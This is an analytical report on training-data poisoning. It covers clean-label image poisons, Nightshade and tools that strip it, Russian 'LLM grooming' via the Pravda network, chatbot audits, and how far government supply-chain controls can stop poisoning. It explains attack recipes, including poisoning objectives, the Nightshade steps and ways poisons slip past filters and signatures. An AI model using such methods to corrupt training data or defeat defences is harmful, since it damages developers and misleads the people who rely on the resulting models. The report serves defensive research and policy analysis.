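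The researchers tested this on a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only its final layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned picture, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on test pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, so ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. The attack always worked partly because the dataset was small. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

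The attack is harder when the developer retrains the whole network. With one poisoned picture, training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues therefore made 50 poisons from different base pictures and blended a copy of the target into each, at an opacity of up to 30%. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this made the model classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In tests that aimed to get aeroplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the aeroplanes the network classified with the least confidence.

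These attacks required the network's parameters. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, designed poisons for networks the attacker can't inspect, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reports successful attacks on networks trained from scratch. The attacker still has to choose the target in advance. Shafahi's team also tested their attack on the same image file they had used to compute the poison. Their results don't show whether it would work on a new picture of the same target, such as the one a security camera takes each time it sees a face.

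### Adversarial examples that ruin a dataset

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tried to ruin a model's accuracy on all pictures. Ideally, the attacker would choose the changes that cause the most errors on clean pictures after somebody has trained a model on the altered ones. But to calculate those changes, he would have to trace the effect of every pixel through the whole training run, which is impractical for a neural network. Fowl and colleagues solved a simpler problem:

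maximise over δ the sum, over training pictures, of L(F(x + δ; θ*), y)

F is the network and θ* is its fixed parameters from earlier training on clean data. This is an ordinary evasion attack on the earlier model. The researchers ran 250 steps of projected gradient descent on each picture and kept its correct label. In a second version, they pushed all pictures of a class towards the same wrong class, such as hens towards ostriches. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures and tested them on clean ones.

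| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Random noise, budget 8/255 | 90.52% | Not reported |
| Pushed towards any wrong class, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Pushed towards any wrong class, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Pushed towards one fixed wrong class, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Pushed towards one fixed wrong class, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

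Two of the poisoned networks did worse than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network that scored 6.25% classified 99.99% of the altered training pictures correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals.

Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features the attack adds. A dog picture altered towards "cat" contains features that networks use to recognise cats, but its label is "dog". A network trained on many such pictures links those features to dogs and then classifies real cats as dogs. In the fixed-class version, the poisoned networks did confuse the same pairs of classes the attack had used. When the researchers replaced each label with the earlier model's wrong answer, so that the altered dog was labelled "cat", accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

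The attack works this well only when the attacker alters nearly all the data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the images altered reached 93.65% accuracy, compared with 93.90% for one trained on the clean 80% alone. With 80% altered, accuracy was still 88.23%. The altered images added almost nothing to training but did little damage, so someone who controls a few expired domains couldn't ruin a model this way.

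The method is more useful to an organisation that controls all the pictures it releases. Fowl's team suggests that social media companies could alter users' photographs to stop others from training on them. In a face-recognition test, the team altered only the photographs of people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

Adversarial training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.01%, while six other defences reached at most 24.61%. Because adversarial training keeps computing new changes, the model has to correctly classify every image within the perturbation budget around each altered picture, including the clean original. However, adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for an ImageNet network trained on clean data.

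### Correct answers from seemingly wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) introduced the relabelling test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They chose a new class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly so that a standard classifier gave it that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks wrongly labelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They then trained new networks on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

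| How the researchers chose the new class | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change, original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same new class for every picture of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If all the altered dogs have the label "cat", a network that relies on a dog's visible shape will learn to call dogs cats and will get them wrong in the test. The networks classified far more pictures correctly than they would have by chance, so they must have learned something else from the altered pictures that also helps to classify ordinary ones.

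Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let f(x) be the strength of some feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. Suppose the average is 0.3, but an attacker's small pixel changes can lower y × f(x) by 0.5 in every picture. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature helps classify ordinary pictures but, on average, points to the wrong class under attack.

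The researchers also did the reverse, building a training set meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced networks with some resistance to attacks. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from patterns in the data that ordinary training rewards a network for using, whether or not people notice them.

Ilyas and colleagues also found support for the conjecture that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same patterns. They compared five network designs, and those that learned more from the seemingly mislabelled pictures were also easier to fool with examples computed on the original network.

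One objection is that the computed changes may contain faint traces of visible features, such as the outline of a cat. In a reply to the paper, Goh found that such traces could account for a small amount of accuracy when the new classes were random. They are less likely to explain the fixed-class result, because the much stronger visible features there point to the wrong answer.

The altered pictures might also reveal the original network's class boundaries without containing any useful features. Fowl and colleagues tested this by having a CIFAR-10 network label photographs from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Training on these labeled photographs didn't give comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so information about the boundaries was not enough on its own.

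Nakkiran, another critic, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Non-robust features therefore can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but argue that models will remain vulnerable as long as they are free to use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that the cause is superposition, the overlap of features inside a network. Both could contribute, since a network could learn non-robust features from the data and also store them in overlapping form.

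It is also unclear how well people can perceive these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images. People may overlook some patterns they are able to see, though the experiment doesn't show that they perceived the features in Ilyas's dataset.

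### Nightshade

Artists can ask AI companies not to train on their work, but crawlers can ignore these requests. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that alters pictures before their owners post them. If a developer trains an image generator on enough altered pictures of dogs, it may draw cats when users ask for dogs.

Image generators learn from huge datasets, but only a small part of the data concerns any one subject. In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns are each associated with fewer than 240,000 pictures (0.04%). So to make a model draw cats instead of dogs, an attacker only has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs and closely related subjects.

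Nightshade prepares the poison in three steps:

1. It selects pictures of dogs whose captions are strongly about dogs.
2. It uses a public image generator to make typical pictures of cats.
3. It alters each dog picture so that the generator's image encoder computes nearly the same features for it as for one of the cats.

The last step minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α × max(d(δ) − p, 0)

where x is the dog, a is the cat, F is the image encoder and d(δ) is an estimate of how visible the change is to people. The penalty, weighted by α, applies only when d(δ) exceeds the budget p. As in Shafahi's attack, the picture keeps its appearance and its correct label but has the features of something else. Using typical, computer-generated cats makes the poisoned pictures push the parameters in similar directions. Ordinary pictures vary more, so their effects partly cancel out.

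Shan and colleagues updated three pretrained generators on 100,000 new captioned pictures plus the poisoned ones, and trained a smaller generator from scratch. They counted an attack as successful if an image classifier didn't recognise the requested subject in the generated picture, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. The attacks succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. A cruder attack on the pretrained generators, which paired dog captions with unaltered pictures of cats, took 750 pictures to reach 85%.

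The damage also spread to related subjects. With 100 poisoned pictures for one subject, Stable Diffusion XL failed on 76% of requests for subjects very close in meaning, but on only 5% of requests for distant ones. Poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each made the model worse at drawing almost anything. This attack is less realistic because those 25,000 pictures made up a fifth of the data in the update.

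The small size of the updates also helps explain why so few poisoned pictures were enough. If 0.1% of captions mention dogs, as Shan and colleagues estimate, 100,000 new pictures include about 100 of dogs, so 100 poisoned pictures equal them in number. Poisoning a subject in the generator trained from scratch took about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean pictures related to that subject. The pretrained generators had learned each subject from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the same ratio holds at that scale, an attacker would need almost 20,000 poisoned pictures for one subject to affect a model trained from scratch on such a dataset.

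The near-constant number that Souly's team found for language-model backdoors therefore doesn't apply to Nightshade, because clean pictures of dogs contradict the poison directly.

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a standalone app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The download count shows strong interest, but not how many altered images reached a training set or whether they affected a commercial generator.

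### Removing the protection

Nightshade reports that the filters it tested didn't work well. A filter for pictures with unusually high training loss and another for pictures that didn't match their captions each caught 47% of the poison and flagged 10% of clean pictures. Automatically writing new captions made little difference, because the captioning model often still described an altered picture of a dog as showing a dog.

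LightShed, a method published in 2025, tries to undo the alteration instead. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, explain that anyone can run a public protection tool on clean pictures to get matching pairs. LightShed trains a network on these pairs to estimate the alteration in a new picture, δ̂, and subtracts it:

x_clean = x − δ̂

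*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied LightShed to pictures altered by Nightshade and by Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style. LightShed gives each picture a confidence score for whether it has been altered. A developer could use the score to discard protected pictures, which would keep them out of the training data, as the artists originally wanted.

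Pleimling and colleagues removed protective alterations from images using general-purpose image models and prompts such as "Denoise this image". Such a model can lose the faint alterations when it compresses the picture, and then produces a clean-looking version. This weakened or defeated the protection in all six schemes they tested. They didn't test Nightshade, but they did test Mist, which, like Glaze, is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's work.

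In the Mist test, the researchers cleaned protected pictures of cats, used them to adapt an image generator, and asked people to compare the results. In at least 87% of pairs, raters found the generator's pictures more faithful to the request when the cat pictures had been cleaned with OpenAI's GPT-4o than when they had been cleaned with LightShed. Only six people took part. LightShed did poorly against Mist, so its performance against one protection tool does not reliably predict its performance against another.

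Nightshade also relies on small changes aimed at an image encoder, and general-purpose models may well remove those too, but this needs a direct test. Cleaning a whole training set would also take a lot of work, because the developer would have to process every picture or first find the altered ones. Artists can't strengthen the protection on pictures that others have already downloaded. Pleimling's team tried to design stronger protection for face pictures by taking the cleaning model into account, but the protection survived on only 17% of a small test set.

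### Backdoor triggers and adversarial patches

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch can look alike in use, since both are conspicuous patterns placed in a scene to make the model give the answer the attacker wants. But the yellow square from the backdoor example works only because the attacker put it in the training data, and he could have used a blue circle instead. The patch that made a classifier answer "toaster" exploited features that the model had already learned from ordinary pictures, so its designers had to compute a suitable pattern.

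Shafahi's attack doesn't require a change to the later input, as triggers and patches do, but it works only on the chosen target.

| | Backdoor trigger | Adversarial patch | Shafahi's clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the attacker change the training data? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the attacker change the later input? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How does the attacker choose the pattern? | Freely | By computing it against a model | By computing it against a model |
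| Which inputs does it affect? | Those with the trigger | Those with the patch | The chosen target |

An investigator who finds a suspicious sticker can test it on a second model trained on unrelated data. If the sticker produces the same wrong answer there, it is probably an adversarial patch, because a backdoor trigger normally has no effect on a model that hasn't learned it. If it doesn't, it could be a patch or a trigger, since many patches don't transfer between models. Retraining the first model without the suspected poison takes more computation but is a clearer test. Retraining should remove a backdoor but will probably leave the weakness that a patch exploits.

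## Reported tampering with training data outside the laboratory

In the experiments on poisoned language models and clean-label attacks, the researchers put altered data into a training set themselves and then measured what the model learned. Outside the laboratory, one person publishes the content, a company that keeps its training data secret trains the model, and somebody else notices a strange answer. To confirm that tampering has affected a model, an investigator has to establish three things:

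1. Someone published or altered the content.
2. The content entered a model's training set.
3. The model changed because of it.

The third step requires comparing what the model did with what it would have done without the content. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training, found it in a web search while answering, or agreed with a leading question.

Propaganda written for human readers can pass all three steps, but it is data poisoning only if the publisher meant to change what a model learns.

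### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that pose as news outlets. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. *The Pravda Network*, a monitoring page from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, links the operation to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

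The first step is well documented, but the motive is inferred. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda so that language models will repeat it. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, calls this the network's "potential intent".

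The network's claims can also reach a model through other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia citations and in the notes that X users attach to posts. A developer who blocks every Pravda domain could still train on a Wikipedia sentence that uses one as its source.

### Four audits of chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, made the claim that Pravda has already influenced AI models widely known. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Shumlianskyi (2025) writes in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* that the test covered 15 false narratives. NewsGuard also reports that in a May 2025 audit,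 one of the chatbots, Claude, gave false information in response to only 3 of 45 prompts.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate in four chatbots. They took five prompts from NewsGuard's report, wrote three about well-known claims that the media had widely debunked, and wrote five that closely followed obscure Pravda stories. They submitted all 13 prompts to four separate instances of each chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern.

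In *Talking points*, an investigation for the think tank ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined which sources chatbots cite about the war in Ukraine. For each of five topics, he wrote a neutral question, a biased question and a "malicious" question that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. He then had the questions translated into four other languages.

| Audit | Chatbots | Test | Result |
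|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, published March 2025 | Ten, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude | 15 false narratives | 33% of answers repeated false claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 22 April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim, 8% referred to a Pravda site |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Claude | 45 prompts | 7% of answers false, none citing Pravda |
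| Maristany de las Casas, published October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek V3.2 | 15 questions in five languages, 300 answers | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, with two links to Pravda |

The 18% is the share of chatbot answers that cited a Russian state outlet, not an error rate, since such an answer can still be correct. The share varied widely with the wording of the question, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones.

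Alyukov and colleagues question the 33% figure. They say NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Four days after the audit appeared, it announced a service to protect AI models from foreign influence operations (NewsGuard, 2025). Outsiders can't easily check the figure, though none of this proves it wrong.

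The 5% average also depends heavily on which four chatbots the researchers included, because Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim.

### Web search and missing sources

None of these audits shows that the chatbots learned Pravda's claims from their training data. A chatbot connected to a search engine can find a Pravda article, summarise it and link to it even if its training data contained nothing from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe Pravda as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. A developer can block a website from search results in minutes, but this doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

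Alyukov's team attribute most of the links they saw to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. For example, if a user asks about an alleged biological laboratory in Armenia that only Pravda sites have described, a search will return those sites. All 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites came from prompts about obscure claims (14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the researchers' own), and none came from the three prompts about well-known claims. Only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim.

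This is good evidence that web search explains the links. It is weaker evidence about training, because a model can repeat something it has learned without giving a link. At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't rely on a Pravda link, and Copilot produced almost all the links, although Gemini made the most errors. Those 17 answers may have come from other web pages, the wording of the prompts or training, but the audit couldn't tell which.

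Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some data voids on purpose. Someone who wanted to influence training would do well to choose subjects that few others write about, since little clean text would contradict him.

To check whether a false answer came from web search or from training data, an auditor could ask the same question with search turned off. If the false answer disappears, search probably supplied it. If it remains, the auditor could ask an earlier version of the model, trained before the claim first appeared. The same false answer from that version would suggest that the wording of the question is the cause.

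NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test, carried out with NewsGuard, that used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. These narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and many are probably too recent to have been in the models' training data, so the test mainly shows how well the products handle what they find online. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but NPR advises more caution with some of the AI summaries that appear above search results.

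Claude did worse in NewsGuard's 2026 test than in its 2025 test. In one answer, it treated a fabricated report in the French magazine *Le Point* as real. Both the model and the false claims used in the test had changed since 2025, so the decline can't be attributed to poisoned training data without further tests.

### From Common Crawl to a trained model

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to following propaganda through all three steps. DFRLab first searched Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use as a source of training text. The archive contained 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site a year later. The site's operators make copying easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of pages that a crawler can follow.

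Common Crawl publishes roughly 2 billion pages a month, and 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one month's release. The pages accumulated over many months, so their share of any one release is presumably smaller. They could make up a far larger share of the text on a particular subject, such as a rumour that few other English-language sites mention. DFRLab predicts that the material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but the pages' presence in an archive doesn't show that a developer kept them or that a model learned from them.

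The researchers tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base had learned. Meta released this large model without the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. They gave it the first sentence of an article and let it continue. If it reproduced the rest, the text was almost certainly in its training data. Even if a model that had not been trained on an article had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, its chance of getting 200 in a row right would be 0.5^200, or about 10^(−60).

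The researchers couldn't use this method to test Pravda because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. They tried it on older material instead.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state outlet, with a false claim about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
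| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| News articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages in the samples checked | No |
| A press release for a Chinese state television documentary, which Glassbridge sites also carry | Press releases on these sites were readable | Almost word for word |

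The Glassbridge propaganda articles were missing from Common Crawl's archive because the sites use a template that loads the text with a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts.

The RT article passes the first two steps. RT published a falsehood, and the article's text was in Llama's training data, though possibly through a copy on another site. The third step is only partly established. Training changed the model enough for it to recite the article when given the opening sentence, but this doesn't show that its answers would affirm the claim when people ask about the laboratories in their own words. The model may also have learned rebuttals, and post-training could change its answers. Persuading readers is also an ordinary motive for RT to publish such an article, so this is not a clear case of data poisoning.

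The failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered the site out, but a model can also learn from a page without being able to reproduce it, especially if the page appeared only once. The test is therefore much better at confirming that a text was in the training data than at showing that it was not.

DFRLab cites the 250-document experiment to support its warning, but that experiment tested a backdoor with a rare trigger, and Pravda's articles contain no such trigger. The false medical articles are a closer comparison, and they had only a small effect at a low dose.

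### Campaigns to feed crawlers corrupted text

Some opponents of AI openly try to damage future models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who hope corrupted material will make AI systems so unreliable that companies stop scraping creative work or building ever larger models. Some want to fill the web with misleading AI-generated pages, while others discuss uploading false information for crawlers to find. Artists who alter their pictures with Nightshade belong to the same movement, though many mainly want to protect their own work.

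These campaigns clearly pass the first step. Poison Fountain, for example, was still sending new text to crawlers in August 2026. There is no comparable evidence for the second or third step. TechRadar cites no model that has become worse and points out that AI companies filter and review their data before training.

The broad aim also makes success harder. The attacks that worked with few poisoned documents taught a model one specific behaviour. A campaign to make a model wrong about everything has to outweigh clean text on every subject, and its contributors write unrelated falsehoods that push the parameters in different directions. TechRadar considers specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies more exposed, because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks.

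Even if a campaign doesn't change a model, it could still keep a website out of the training data, because developers may discard a site whose pages are full of nonsense. The developers would also have to pay for the filtering.

### Theft, malicious code and altered records

Stealing training data does not poison it, although news of a break-in at a company that stores or labels such data often raises that fear. If an intruder copies a million labelled photographs, the model trained on them is unaffected unless he also changes a picture or a label. He could later use what he learned to design poisoned data, but that would be a second attack.

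Official guidance on AI suppliers gives more evidence of data leaks than of altered data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cites one survey in which around 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak, and another in which 13% reported breaches of their AI systems. Neither figure measures how many intruders altered training data, and the guidance describes no case in which a labelling contractor's labels were changed.

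The same guidance does describe tampering with other parts of the supply chain. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI software library so that installing it also installed a cryptocurrency miner. In 2025, researchers found that people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing platforms. These attacks harm the computer that loads the file. Investigators can identify the malicious code and see what it does, whereas a poisoned record may look like any other photograph or paragraph.

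After a break-in at a dataset host, the best evidence of whether files were changed would come from copies downloaded beforehand. If the old and new copies have the same cryptographic hash, the intruder didn't alter those files. A labelling contractor's customers may have no earlier copy to compare, because the contractor creates the labels. They could have other workers relabel a random sample, which would probably reveal widespread changes but could easily miss a few dozen altered labels.

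### The claim that poisoning is already happening

In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries published a revised version of this guidance. A short case study in it says joint reporting has "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". The case study names no attacker, victim or dataset, but adds that other research from 2025 found that "several organisations" had been victims.

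The joint reporting is almost certainly *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published in May 2025. It is the only document linked on the page with the case study in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's edition of the March text.

*AI Data Security*, by the NSA and partner agencies, doesn't identify a confirmed case of data poisoning. It states that "malicious actors employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process", but only in a general description of the threat, without citing an incident. For web datasets, the agencies rely on 2023 work by Carlini's team, who showed that attacks were cheap and practical but found no past attacks when they searched for them. The agencies call such attacks "viable threats", which is a fair summary of that evidence. They may know of real cases from intelligence or confidential reports, but readers can't check this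 from the published text.

The second half of the claim has a different origin. The October 2025 version said that "around 25% of organisations" had been victims of data poisoning, and the March revision changed this to "several". The 25% figure probably came from Muncaster (2025), in *The state of information security report 2025*, a survey of 3,001 information security staff in the UK and the US, 26% of whom said their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous twelve months. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that such attacks had until then seemed "more theoretical than widespread".

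The survey is weak evidence for so large a change. Respondents chose from a list of incident types, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone checked their answers. More of them reported poisoning (26%) than ransomware (19%), although poisoning is hard to detect and ransomware comes with a demand for payment. Many firms that use AI also buy finished models and have no training data of their own to poison. Some respondents may have counted attempted attacks, bad data or false answers from a chatbot as poisoning. In the same survey, 71% said their business had been fined over data protection in the past year, which also seems too high. IO, the company behind the survey, sells software for managing security and compliance.

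If the 26% figure were accurate, about 780 of the surveyed businesses would have been poisoned in a single year. If only 1% of those incidents led to a detailed public account, we would expect about eight accounts from this sample alone, and the chance of none would be 0.99^780, or about 0.04%. Yet the agencies' case study on organisations affected by data poisoning gave the percentage without describing any example.

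### How much the lack of confirmed cases shows

None of the cases above is a confirmed, deliberate attack that passes all three steps. This is reassuring only to the extent that investigators would have been likely to confirm such an attack if one had happened.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker has poisoned a particular model. If investigators would confirm 90% of such attacks, hearing of no confirmation should lower the estimate to

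(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If they would confirm only 5%, the same silence lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

The rate of confirmation is unknown but probably low. Ordinary tests and ordinary users are unlikely to set off a backdoor. Most large developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check the second step. According to Maristany de las Casas, limited access to data prevents anyone from telling whether LLM grooming is happening on a large scale. To establish the third step, someone would have to retrain the model without the suspect content or find a convincing substitute for retraining. A developer who discovered an attack might also prefer to fix it quietly.

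The lack of reported cases is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. If each successful attack had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, a single attack would stay hidden 95% of the time, but a hundred would all stay hidden only 0.6% of the time. However, attacks that share a method may all go undetected for the same reason, so the chance of a hundred staying hidden could be higher than 0.6%.

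Evidence can also arrive years after the attack, because someone has to crawl the pages, a developer has to train on them, and outsiders need access to the resulting model. In 2026, DFRLab's researchers were working with a model whose training data ended in 2023. They could repeat their test on Pravda's articles once a developer releases a comparable base model trained on text from 2025.

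## What data supply chain controls can and cannot stop

Two sets of government guidance recommend controls for the data supply chain. The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

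The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance for organisations that develop or deploy AI. It published the guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the revision added advice on quarantining data and testing model performance. Under the guidance, each organisation decides which measures to prioritise.

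Both documents advise organisations to choose reliable sources, record where data came from, check that it hasn't changed, clean it before training, and compare the answers of several models. They also recommend ordinary security measures, such as encryption and access controls, which keep intruders out of a developer's database. Sherman points out that these security measures don't adequately address poisoned training data. A developer who downloads an altered picture from the web adds it to the database herself.

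### Signatures and append-only records

An intruder who replaces a dataset on its publisher's website can replace the published hash as well. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher has a secret key and a matching public key, and signs a dataset D by computing

s = Sign(secret key, H(D))

where H is a cryptographic hash function. A user who downloads a file D' uses the public key to check s against H(D'). The check succeeds only if D' is identical to D and the signer had the secret key. The user must also be sure that the public key really belongs to the publisher, so the NSA recommends certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of keys. It advises publishers to sign the original data, and anyone who later revises the data to sign the new version.

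The NSA also recommends a provenance database with an append-only ledger, a record that people can add to but can't secretly rewrite. One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

If an engineer alters entry 40 of 1,000, every hash from the 40th to the last changes, and anyone who saved the latest hash will notice. When a developer crops a photograph, the cropped version becomes a new entry and the original stays. The NSA advises developers to check the database's certificate at every training run. If the check fails, they should stop the training and audit the whole database.

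These records make tampering inside a developer's own systems hard to hide. They also help a developer recover from an attack elsewhere. If she learns that a domain changed owners in March, she can find every picture she has downloaded from it since then and retrain without them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose an attacker buys a cat breeder's expired domain and replaces a cat photo with a picture of a truck before the curator first visits the site. The curator, acting in good faith, hashes and signs the truck picture with its caption about a cat, and every later check succeeds. The check only tests whether the downloaded data matches what the curator signed, so it can't detect data that was already unsafe at signing.

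The NSA therefore recommends that curators periodically revisit the addresses on their lists, inspect any content that has changed, and remove or flag it, since signatures can't do this for them. For pictures, it recommends content credentials, which are signed information attached to a file that can record its origin and edits. The NSA notes that credentials alone don't show whether a picture is true. An artist could also attach accurate credentials to a picture she had altered with Nightshade.

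### Bills of materials and supplier certificates

An AI bill of materials lists what went into an AI system, such as its datasets, pretrained models and software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require one from suppliers and to choose models whose lists include the sources of their training data. A company with good lists can find out which of its models used a compromised dataset, but it has to learn of the compromise some other way.

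The NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier who never looked for poison could honestly sign this. Suppose that 1% of datasets contain poison and a supplier's checks would find it one time in ten. A certificate then lowers the chance of poison from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%

If the checks would find poison nine times in ten, the chance that data which passed them is poisoned falls to about 0.1%. The buyer therefore needs to know how the supplier checked the data. The NSA says that suppliers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works, such as test results, but concedes that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for web-scale data.

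### Quarantine and filtering

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to store outside data on an isolated system, scan it automatically, and move it to their own systems only after it passes. Isolation works well against a file with malicious code, which causes harm when somebody opens it. A poisoned photograph has no effect until a model trains on it, so isolation protects the model only if the scan detects the poisoning.

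The NSA recommends anomaly detection, which removes records that differ statistically from the rest. This can catch random gibberish, but attackers design clean-label poison to look ordinary. In a dataset of a million pictures, 1,000 of them poisoned, a filter as accurate as the caption check in the Nightshade tests would remove only 470 of the poisoned pictures, along with 99,900 clean ones.

The NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This can help against poison that clean data contradicts, such as Nightshade's, but the 250-document result suggests it does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

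Both documents recommend monitoring a model's performance after training. The NSA suggests that a slow decline probably means real-world data has drifted away from the training data, while a sudden, large change is more likely to come from an attack. A well-made backdoor causes neither kind of change, so this monitoring would probably miss it.

### Agreement between websites

For newly crawled web data, the NSA repeats a suggestion by Carlini's team to trust a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. The NSA considers lists of trusted domains too arbitrary to rely on.

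If an attacker controls each website with an independent probability q, the chance that he controls all of m given sites is q^m, which is one in a million for three sites and a q of 1%. But he can also publish the same picture and caption on three domains of his own. The rule then only makes him pay for three domains instead of one, unless the developer can tell that they have the same owner.

It can be hard to tell when websites share an owner. The Pravda network has about 150 sites, so even a rule that admitted only content that appeared on 100 sites could let in its articles, while excluding most legitimate web pages.

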